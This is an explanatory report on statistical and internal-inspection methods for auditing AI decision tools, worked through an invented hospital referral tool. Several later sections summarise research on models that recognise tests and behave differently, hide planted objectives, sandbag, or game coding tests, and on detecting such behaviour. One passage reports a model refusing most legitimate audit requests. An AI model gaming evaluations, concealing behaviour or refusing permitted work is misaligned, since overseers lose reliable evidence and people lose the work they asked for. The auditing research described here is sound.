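1. They collect a test set, for instance 1,000 prompts, and estimate the probability p that each one leads to the harmful behaviour.
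2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory explains why the line should be roughly straight.
4. They extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst in 100,000.

Suppose the worst 1 percent of prompts each have a probability of at least 0.0001, and the worst 0.1 percent at least 0.001. Between these two thresholds, the natural logarithm of the probability moves a quarter of the way to zero, from −9.2 to −6.9. If it moves a quarter of the remaining distance with each further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.006, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.02.

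Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across their main tests, the method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time. To save computation, they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is only a stand-in for harm in general. Angell and colleagues later combined the approach with importance sampling, which let them count any harmful answer. Their estimates for 30 percent of a set of reworded requests were good predictors of the worst cases among the rest.

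Going from one hospital's 200 files to the 6,000 that 30 hospitals handle in a year is a 30-fold extrapolation, smaller than the 100-fold one from 900 to 90,000. But the method needs a probability for each file, and a tool that always gives the same advice on the same file yields only probabilities of zero or one. With ten points to fit, a few unusual files could also badly skew the line. The hardest assumption to defend is that the test files and future files come from the same distribution. If none of the 200 includes a photographed scan report, the fitted line won't reflect the tool's inability to read them.

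### Searching without access to the model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only queries to estimate the share of prompts that cause extreme behaviour. The researchers generate 1,000 random prompts, keep the 10 percent with the worst results, and vary these to get a new set with results at least as bad. Each round reaches behaviour about ten times as rare as the round before. If three rounds of selection each keep a tenth, and 30 percent of the final set crosses the threshold for extreme behaviour, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or three in 10,000.

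Eshra and colleagues studied extremely long or endlessly repetitive answers. They estimated probabilities of a few in 10,000 with 3,700 queries, including for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could reach only through its public interface. But their prompts were strings of word fragments generated by a mathematical procedure, and a safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial ones for that model. Using a different procedure changed some estimates a hundredfold. They say their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A similar search could show that the referral tool has a weakness, but not how many patients would encounter it.

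For even rarer prompts, the estimates can fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied small models and probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched through text often found no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of zero, which a reader could mistake for proof of safety. Methods that used the model's internal computations avoided these zero estimates, but one of them tended to overestimate the probability.

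### Inputs, judges and behaviour in use

A test result is evidence about real patients only if the inputs are realistic, someone can reliably judge the answers, and the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Some methods meet these conditions much better than others.

| Method | Realistic inputs | Reliable judge | Model behaves as in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test on real files | Yes, apart from the changed detail | Not needed to find a difference | Yes, if the auditor tests the installed tool |
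| Replay of past cases | Yes, while new patients resemble old ones | Specialists, unless the right answers are known | Only if the test set-up matches the live system |
| Importance sampling | Only if the chosen prompts are | Needed for every answer | An altered copy answers, and the weights correct for this |
| Extrapolation from the worst prompts | Assumed | Needed, or a stand-in such as a keyword | Only if the settings match |
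| Search through random prompts | No | Simple for length or repetition, hard for medical advice | Yes, but on prompts that no user would write |

As with reviews of real decisions, the judge must fault sound answers less often than the tool fails, which is hard when failures are very rare. In OpenAI's simulation and in importance sampling, the judge is a language model. Specialists are likely to be more reliable on a surgical referral, but they can't read 10,000 files. The paired test avoids the problem of judges' mistakes, because if changing only the group label changes the advice, the advice is suspect whichever answer was right, unless the groups need different care.

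An AI system's settings can affect its answers more than the patient's details do. In Young and Matthews' tests, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same white male patients ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models and settings. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made it offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. An auditor should therefore send test files through the hospital's own installation, since a provider's demonstration version may use different settings.

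A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and, by OpenAI's count, 5.1 percent of simulated ones. In tests for scheming or cheating, the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 1 to 27 percent of cases, compared with about one case in 5,000 in real use.

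Auditors who invent patients for the referral tool run the same risk that the model will recognise the test, especially if their files are tidier than real notes. They can check by mixing invented files with real ones and asking the underlying model to tell them apart, though a model that falsifies its answers to auditors could deliberately sort them wrongly. Real files are the hardest to recognise as tests, so a hospital that gets only 200 a year should keep every one exactly as the tool received it.

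## What can outcomes not show, however many there are?

Most of the problems discussed so far shrink as cases accumulate, but some questions would stay open even after a million cases because the record doesn't contain the facts needed to answer them. Statisticians say that data "identify" a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would reveal its value. Auditors should check whether their data identify the answer before they calculate a sample size, because otherwise more of the same data won't help.

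### Patients whom nobody examined

In the invented example, specialists examine every patient the tool refers and none of those it turns down, so the hospital learns which referrals were right but not whether surgery would have helped the other patients. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which "label" means the right answer for a case. One of their examples was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

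Suppose doctors always follow the tool, which refers half of all patients, and 38 percent of those referred turn out to need surgery.

| Record | Referred | Referred and needing surgery | Turned down, need unknown | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one year | 100 | 38 | 100 | 0 to 50 percent |
| 30 hospitals, one year | 3,000 | 1,140 | 3,000 | 0 to 50 percent |
| 30 hospitals, 100 years | 300,000 | 114,000 | 300,000 | 0 to 50 percent |

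The lower bound assumes that no patient the tool turned down needed surgery, and the upper bound assumes that all of them did. The tool could likewise be missing anywhere from 0 to 72 percent (100 out of 138) of the patients who need surgery. The upper figures are implausible, but nothing in the record rules them out. A hospital that counts every refusal as correct unless someone complains is reporting the lower bound. The 1.5 percent bound after a clean year held only because the example assumed that someone eventually recognises every failure.

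The range narrows when the hospital learns about more of the patients it turned down. If 80 of the 100 later had a full assessment for other reasons, and one of those 80 needed surgery, the failure rate would be between 0.5 and 10.5 percent. The range is still 10 points wide because the hospital doesn't know whether the other 20, who make up 10 percent of all patients, needed surgery.

Replaying old cases through a new tool leaves a similar gap. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes consulting work for a company that made very small loans. When a human officer had granted a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But loans the officer had refused had no repayment record, so there was no such check when the system would have granted them.

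Some questions can be answered even when outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can overstate performance. But they show that an auditor can sometimes prove that another algorithm would be more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

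### Filling in the missing outcomes

The easiest way to narrow the range is to assume something about the missing patients. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods that assume a limit on how much unselected people differ from selected ones. If the auditor assumes that patients the tool turned down need surgery at most a quarter as often as those it referred, then at most 9.5 percent of the patients turned down need surgery, and the failure rate is at most about 4.8 percent. The auditor can't confirm the assumption from the record, so they have to defend it on medical grounds.

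Differences between decision-makers can also help. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict judge would detain, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to compare algorithms with people. If one hospital set the tool to refer 80 percent of its patients, only 20 percent would have an unknown need, and the hospital could check what happened to those whom the usual cut-off would have excluded. The results would apply to other hospitals only if their patients were similar, and they wouldn't cover patients whom everyone turns down. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that outcomes for such people are never known, and it uses agreement among experts as a partial substitute. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would build any mistake they share into the audit.

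It is better to choose patients for a second opinion at random. Suppose the hospital sends a random one in five of the patients the tool turned down for a full assessment, which comes to 20 patients a year. If none needs surgery, the upper confidence bound is 14 percent of the patients turned down, or 7 percent of all decisions. If 30 hospitals did this and none of the patients needed surgery, the bound would fall to 0.25 percent of all decisions. Random selection makes the question answerable, though slowly. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proposes a similar check for companies that release changes to AI products after offline tests alone, in which they run a live experiment on a random fraction of the changes they would otherwise have released without one.

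A second opinion is only a specialist's judgement. To learn whether surgery would have helped, researchers would have to offer it to some patients at random, which is ethical only where specialists are unsure whether it helps.

Hospitals can instead show doctors the tool's advice for randomly chosen patients. Suppose doctors see the advice for 1,000 patients and decide without it for another 1,000. They refer 190 patients who need surgery in the first group and 150 in the second. Nobody knows how many patients needed surgery in total, but the number should be about the same in both groups, so the advice prevented doctors from missing about 40 patients per 1,000.

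Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove the general version of this result. A trial of this kind identifies the difference between two error rates, but not either rate on its own. The result requires that the advice affect outcomes only through the decision, which would not hold if, say, doctors told patients about the advice and the patients then behaved differently. In their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of about 1,900 bail hearings. The assessment did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They could calculate only bounds for the algorithm acting alone, but these were narrow enough to show that it would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes.

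Detecting the 4-point difference in the hospital example with 80 percent power would require about 2,760 patients. Reaching that number would take 14 years at one hospital or five and a half months at 30.

### Why success rates can mislead about discrimination

An auditor with outcomes only for referred patients might compare how often those in each group turn out to need surgery. If 45 percent of referred patients in group B need it, but only 35 percent in group A, the tool seems to refer group B patients only when their need is unusually clear. The economist Gary Becker proposed this comparison, called the outcome test, in work on lending. He reasoned that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably applied a stricter standard to them.

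The outcome test compares averages, but a double standard affects people close to the threshold. Ayres's *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (2002) gave the first detailed discussion of the resulting error, which is called infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example. Police search every driver who has at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Searches therefore succeed 75 percent of the time for white drivers and 50 percent of the time for Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest that police search Black drivers on weaker grounds, although the threshold is the same for both groups.

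The test can also miss a double standard. Suppose the referral tool requires at least a 20 percent chance of needing surgery for group A and 40 percent for group B. Patients in group A have either a 5 or a 60 percent chance, while group B also includes patients with a 30 percent chance. The tool does not refer the patients with a 30 percent chance, though it would have referred them if they were in group A. In both groups, 60 percent of the referred patients need surgery, so the success rates are equal despite the different thresholds.

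Adding the selection rates doesn't always help. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical search and success rates but opposite discrimination:

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched, in both situations | 71 percent | 64 percent |
| Share of searches that succeed, in both situations | 39 percent | 44 percent |
| Search threshold in the first situation | 30 percent | 35 percent |
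| Search threshold in the second situation | 30 percent | 25 percent |

Police discriminate against red drivers in the first situation and against blue drivers in the second, where blue drivers' risks are more spread out and police can more easily tell the innocent from the guilty. The researchers developed a test that estimates the thresholds and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Even that many stops were not enough to identify the thresholds, so the researchers had to assume that the driver's race and the police department affect risk separately.

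Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, show when comparing selection rates and success rates is enough. A group with both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate faces a higher threshold if the ratio of the two groups' risk distributions steadily rises or steadily falls with risk. Roughly, this assumption requires good decisions to be equally difficult for both groups. They found that it holds approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. The assumption is doubtful for the referral tool if group B has an unusual form of the condition, because those patients' files may be harder to read.

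A more direct solution is to compare patients just above the cut-off, who should need surgery equally often in both groups. To do this, the auditor needs the tool's scores and enough patients. One hospital refers about eight group B patients a year, of whom perhaps one will be close to the cut-off.

### When the outcome measure is wrong

Sometimes every outcome is known but measures the wrong thing. The best-known example is the cost-based algorithm mentioned earlier, a commercial product that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that expensive patients needed help. It did not use race.

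The algorithm looked fair when judged by costs, because Black and white patients with the median score went on to cost similar amounts ($5,147 and $4,995). But health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients at the score that automatically qualified them for the programme had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients at that score. The researchers calculated that selecting equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

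They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the highest-risk group | Share of active chronic conditions in that group | Black share of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent | 21.0 percent |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent | 26.7 percent |

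The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index of cost and health, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. New York regulators identified the algorithm as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro and wrote to the company. They told it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product.

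*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". An audit of 3.7 million patients that looked only at costs would have made a false conclusion more precise. An output-only audit could have found the bias, but only if it used health records to measure the outcome.

The referral tool could have the same fault if its provider trained it to predict doctors' past referrals. Suppose 40 patients a year need surgery and doctors overlook 18 of them, close to the share that Fennig and colleagues' notes suggested. A tool that copied the doctors perfectly would miss the same 18, and an audit that used past referrals as the right answers would find no errors.

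*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and suggests comparing several health outcomes or running a planned experiment. An auditor can use design documents to decide which comparison to make. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that documentation state who chose the labels and how they produced them, and highlight proxies such as cost. Any measure used in place of a proxy also needs checking. For example, a count of diagnoses understates illness in people who rarely see a doctor, which is one reason to look at blood pressure and laboratory results as well, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

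### Faults that the record never triggers

Two versions of the referral tool could be identical except that the second turns down every patient whose scan comes from a scanner that no hospital has bought yet. Both would have given the same advice in all 6,000 of last year's cases, so a hospital couldn't learn which version it has from any analysis of those cases. If neither made a mistake, the record supports a failure rate of at most 0.05 percent for patients and files like last year's, but it doesn't support any limit for next year's if the hospitals buy the scanner.

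A tool that reads only ten yes-or-no facts about each patient can receive 1,024 different files. If the record contains 200 of these, 2^824 possible tools would agree on every recorded case and differ somewhere on the rest. Most of them would be absurd, and auditors reasonably expect similar patients to get similar advice. But that expectation comes from outside the record, and it is weakest for a new patient population or an unusual input. More cases help only if they include such patients or inputs.

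Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, calculate a minimum error rate for approval decisions when a safe system and a harmful one have the same audit record. Any rule that uses only the record must treat the two systems alike. If it approves with probability p and rejects with probability q, it is wrong about the harmful system with probability p and about the safe one with probability q. A rule that abstains 20 percent of the time has p + q = 0.8, so it has an error rate of at least 40 percent on one of the two systems.

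Behera and Payal also built 272 pairs of simulated systems with identical records but opposite effects after release. A monitor using outcomes collected after release and labelled by group could distinguish the safe system from the harmful one in all 272 pairs once it had 20,000 observations. The 30 hospitals would take more than three years to collect that many. In a separate experiment that varied the size of the harm, the rarity of the group and the share of missing outcomes, the monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four of 18 settings. Because the pairs were designed to match, this work doesn't show how often real systems have such hidden faults.

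Waiting for fresh outcomes also means patients are harmed before the problem is found. An auditor who suspects a particular condition can build test cases for it. For conditions nobody has thought of, a hospital can use software to flag files unlike any in the record and send them to a specialist. The hospital can also return to reviewing every decision when its scanners or patients change. Design documents also help if they list the equipment and populations in the training data.

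### What internal inspection can't supply

Inspecting the tool itself could help with several of these problems. Its code may show that it uses different cut-offs for the two groups, or that it predicts past referrals instead of medical need. An auditor with access to the model might also find out how it would handle a type of file it has never received.

An auditor could trace every step of the computation that led the tool to turn a patient down and still not know whether surgery would have helped. The training data usually have the same gap, because their surgical outcomes come from patients whom earlier doctors chose to refer. Using the same cut-off for two groups treats them equally only if the same score means the same chance of needing surgery in both, and checking this below the cut-off requires examining patients. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the algorithm they studied predicted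 costs, but they needed the patients' health records to learn how much sicker the Black patients were.

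## When must auditors inspect the model itself?

An auditor who inspects the model itself might find in a day a fault that would take decades to show up in one hospital's record. What the auditor can learn this way depends on the kind of system and which parts the provider is willing to open.

### What there is to inspect

| What the auditor examines | What it can show | Example with the referral tool |
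|---|---|---|
| Rules and code | Cut-offs, exceptions and the facts that the system uses | The code skips any page stored as a photograph |
| Training data | The patients and the "right answers" that the system learned from | The data contain nobody with group B's form of the condition |
| Weights and activations | How the model gets from a file to its advice | The model works out a patient's ethnicity from other details |

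Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. The weights are the same for every patient, but the activations depend on the patient's file. The network works in layers, each using the results of the one before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

Code and training data are usually the easiest to understand. A search of the training data might show within minutes that group B is missing. The auditor would then know which test cases to build, although the gap wouldn't prove that the tool fails these patients. Casper and colleagues give this help in choosing tests as one of their main reasons for asking providers for such material.

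### Systems simple enough to read

Suppose the referral tool were a points system. It gives a patient three points if two drugs have failed, two if a scan shows damage and one if seizures occur every week. It subtracts two points if the patient is over 60 and refers anyone with four points or more.

These four yes-or-no facts allow only 16 kinds of patient. An auditor who checks all 16 will find that the formula requires younger patients to have failed drug treatment and to show one other sign, while patients over 60 must have all three signs. This holds for every future patient, and the auditor can establish it without looking at past cases. Whether older patients should face a stricter rule is a medical question that the auditor can't settle from the formula.

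With only 16 kinds of patient, the auditor doesn't need to see the formula, because running them all through the tool would give the same result. Reading the formula matters more when there are too many combinations to try but the rules are still simple enough to follow. The UK's liver formula uses 28 facts about patients and donors, which is too many to try every combination, but anyone with the formula could have worked out the effect of adding cancer before the scheme allocated its first liver.

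A large language model has billions of weights, and a single weight rarely means anything on its own. Auditors therefore use tools that summarise the model's activations. A common one is a probe, a small model trained to predict something from those activations, such as whether an answer is a lie. A probe's prediction can be wrong, so it is evidence about the model but doesn't directly show the rules the model follows.

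### What access is worth in different audits

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing further into the model, making more queries and using a larger probe. For each combination of these resources, they trained a probe to carry out the audit and tested it on cases not used in its training. If two combinations give the same accuracy, an auditor can substitute one resource for another.

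**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained 1,650 small neural networks on made-up data with five inputs. A probe then estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions from 4 to 100 queries. Access to hidden layers reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps, by 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was large enough to use them.

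A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to measure it. An auditor who wants to compare the referral tool's selection rates would probably gain more from additional realistic test files than from access to the model.

In the falsified-answers task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, and the probe had to detect these substitutions. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

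Probes given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. An auditor who doubts that a provider is reporting real answers therefore needs more than the answers, or a way to run the tool without the provider's involvement.

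In the test on lies, the researchers used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Access to one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts, higher than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers. Combining that layer with 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

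These scores apply to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on new ones, such as a model pretending not to know an answer. On one new kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often worsened results on new kinds, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the original kind.

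The design gave the auditor advantages that a hospital wouldn't have. In the first two tasks, the researchers trained each probe on more than 1,000 other models for which they knew the right answer, and nobody has 1,000 referral tools with known faults. In the third task, about half of the transcripts were lies. A probe for wrongly withheld referrals would need a similar supply of known failures. At a failure rate of 1 percent, one hospital would take 25 years to record 50.

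The fairness results also come from the best of 64 runs, and an auditor with one attempt should expect to do worse. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a better method might achieve more with the same resources. They did not test access to weights or training data, so their results don't show how much that access would help.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows mathematically that auditors can use fewer samples if they have more access. An auditor who can only draw samples from a real population needs a number of samples proportional to 1/g², where g is the margin the audit has to resolve. If the auditor can also choose the random numbers that drive a data generator, the number needed is proportional to 1/g. Leaving constants aside, a margin of one percentage point takes 10,000 samples in the first case and 100 in the second. A hospital could use the second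 method only if it had a generator that produced realistic patients.

### An exchange rate between inspection and observation

For a small deployment, it would help to know how many clean decisions provide as much evidence as an inspection. Suppose the tool either has a defect that causes a failure in a share q of decisions, or is sound and never fails in this way. An auditor inspects the model for the defect. The inspection's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it finds the defect if present, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports the defect in a sound tool.

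1. A defective tool passes the inspection with probability 1 − s, and a sound tool passes with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − s)/(1 − f).
2. A defective tool handles a decision without failure with probability 1 − q, and a sound tool always does. Each clean decision therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by 1 − q, and n of them multiply the odds by (1 − q)^n.
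3. The inspection is worth n clean decisions if the two multipliers are equal, so (1 − q)^n = (1 − s)/(1 − f).
4. Taking logarithms gives n = ln((1 − s)/(1 − f)) / ln(1 − q).

If the inspection finds 80 percent of such defects and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of sound tools, a pass multiplies the odds of such a defect by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

| Share of decisions in which the defect causes a failure | Clean decisions that a pass is worth | Time at one hospital |
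|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 29 | 8 weeks |
| 1 percent | 150 | 9 months |
| 0.1 percent | 1,500 | 7.5 years |

Inspection is therefore most useful for defects that rarely cause a failure, if it can find them as easily as defects that often do. If current patients never trigger a defect, q is zero, and no number of decisions without a failure can replace the inspection.

Suppose the auditor believes there is a 20 percent chance of a defect that causes failures in 1 percent of decisions, and wants to reduce that chance to 1 percent. The auditor would need 320 decisions without a failure if there were no inspection, or 170 if the system passed one. An auditor who uses conservative Bayesian inference could use a pass to justify a higher starting confidence.

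If the tool fails the inspection, the odds of a defect rise by a factor of s/f, which is eight in this example. The chance of a defect goes from 20 percent to 67 percent, and it would take about 207 clean decisions to bring it back down. The false-alarm rate largely determines how seriously to take a failed inspection, but it hardly affects the value of a pass, which would be worth 160 clean decisions instead of 150 if there were no false alarms.

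The formula assumes that, if the tool has the defect, the chance that the inspection misses it does not depend on whether the record does. This assumption fails when both tend to miss the same faults. For example, if an inspector studies the model's activations only on last year's files, the inspection and the record will both miss a fault that appears only with scans unlike those in the files. Passing the inspection then adds less evidence that the tool is free of the defect than the formula suggests.

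An inspection's sensitivity, the share of real defects it finds, is harder to establish because nobody has a complete list of those defects. Researchers can measure it only by planting defects in models and counting how many auditors find.

### Experiments with planted flaws

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games in which human teams looked for planted behaviours. In one, by Marks and colleagues, a language model had a hidden objective, and three of four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with both the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not, so the result doesn't show which of the two resources mattered. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

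Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The agent questioned a model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and won if any of them was right.

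| What the agent could use | Games won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5 percent |
| Conversation plus the best black-box tool | 58.0 percent |
| Conversation plus a tool that altered activations to encourage honesty | 22.3 percent |

The best black-box tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. None of the tools that worked on activations did as well overall, though some helped with particular models. With one that breaks activations down into recognisable themes, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in eight games out of 16, up from one. With either of two prompt-writing tools, it found the bias in 15.

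Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The activations pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The experiment therefore measures the agent's skill as well as the value of access. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and a more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

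Many clinical models are much smaller than these. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit the networks. One network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated these patients' odds of dying by a factor of about five.

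| What Astra had | Audits that found the biased group | Audits of a sound network that raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, but no means of running calculations | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Weights and a calculation tool | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Queries and a calculation tool, but no weights | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The ability to calculate mattered more than the weights. In a separate test, Astra used the calculation tool to look for planted relationships in networks of up to 38,401 weights. It found the relationship in all 39 runs, and again did as well without the weights as with them. Instructions also mattered, as Astra had declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network before Liu and Yang told it to make its own reasonable assumptions. A simple search program also found the biased group, taking less than a second, but it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

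Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, then tested models trained on data from real patients in a large stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left eight others unchanged. Each flaw was an underestimated risk for one group, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. Astra audited each model three times without seeing its weights. It found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models and almost always listed it first. It missed only the smallest of the reversed effects.

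Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count, while 15 percent of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unchanged models. If an auditor treated any reported problem as a failed inspection, a failure would raise the odds of a planted flaw by at most 14 percent. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each report against the model before a person reads it.

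These two studies suggest that an auditor can often assess a small clinical model without seeing its weights. But the models had at most 25 inputs, and Astra could run calculations on large numbers of invented patients. The referral tool reads pages of free text, and no auditor could cover the possible files in the same way. The flaws in the stroke models were also large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to search for those three kinds found all 24.

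### How far to trust a measured sensitivity

The stroke experiment supports a sensitivity between 80 and 99 percent. In that range, if the false-alarm rate is 10 percent and the defect causes failures in 1 percent of decisions, a pass provides as much evidence as 150 to 450 clean decisions. The range is wide because the three audits of each model always gave the same verdict, so 72 audits provided as much information as 24. For the same reason, an auditor who repeats an inspection three times should not count the results as three separate passes.

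The way researchers plant a flaw can matter more than the number of trials. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51 percent for the easiest group of models and 22 percent for the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers trained them. AuditBench did not measure a false-alarm rate, but if it were 10 percent, a pass would be as much evidence as about 61 clean decisions at the higher success rate and 14 at the lower one. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose flaw was not planted.

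In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of a language model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then audited 163 of these models, with and without three tools that worked on the models' activations. All three tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias.

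Training a model to have a bias can also damage its other abilities. Models with the racial bias showed it more clearly in their activations when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but models with the gender bias showed it less clearly when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and the damage may not cause the difference. But they mean that auditors can't simply assume that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones and lower their estimate of the tools' sensitivity to compensate.

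A provider that offers an inspection as evidence should therefore report which planted defects the inspection found, how large they were and who planted them. For the referral tool, the most useful trial would involve planting faults like the ones the hospital fears, such as ignoring photographed reports, in copies of the actual model. An auditor would then inspect these copies and some without planted faults, without knowing which were which.

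### When internal evidence misleads

Even accurate internal evidence can support the wrong conclusion. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had an AI auditor write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For some reports, the auditor received notes on the passage itself, and for others it received evidence from the activations of a second model that had processed the passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

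| | Notes on the passage | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of evidence per report | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Correctness | 4.68 | 4.60 |
| Support for claims in the passage | 4.52 | 3.25 |
| Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Yoo then gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage, and the auditor cited it almost as often. Reviewers found that 39 of the 60 reports described the policy largely correctly but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who knew the policy would probably have trusted the other 36.

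The auditor was a small model, and understanding a policy passage hardly requires another model's activations. An expert inspecting the referral tool might be more careful. But any audit team could run the same test on itself by swapping in activations from an unrelated case. If its report would be much the same, the real activations contributed little or nothing to its conclusions.

Charts that explain a model's behaviour can also hide bias. Huang and Hooker describe a chart, common in insurance, that shows how a model's average prediction changes with one factor, such as the driver's age. To draw it, software combines each age with every customer's other details, including combinations that hardly exist, such as a young driver with decades of experience. They report that a model can look neutral on age in such a chart while its predictions for real customers remain biased. They advise examining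 the model's outputs for real groups of customers. A hospital that did this would again have only its 20 group B patients a year to examine.

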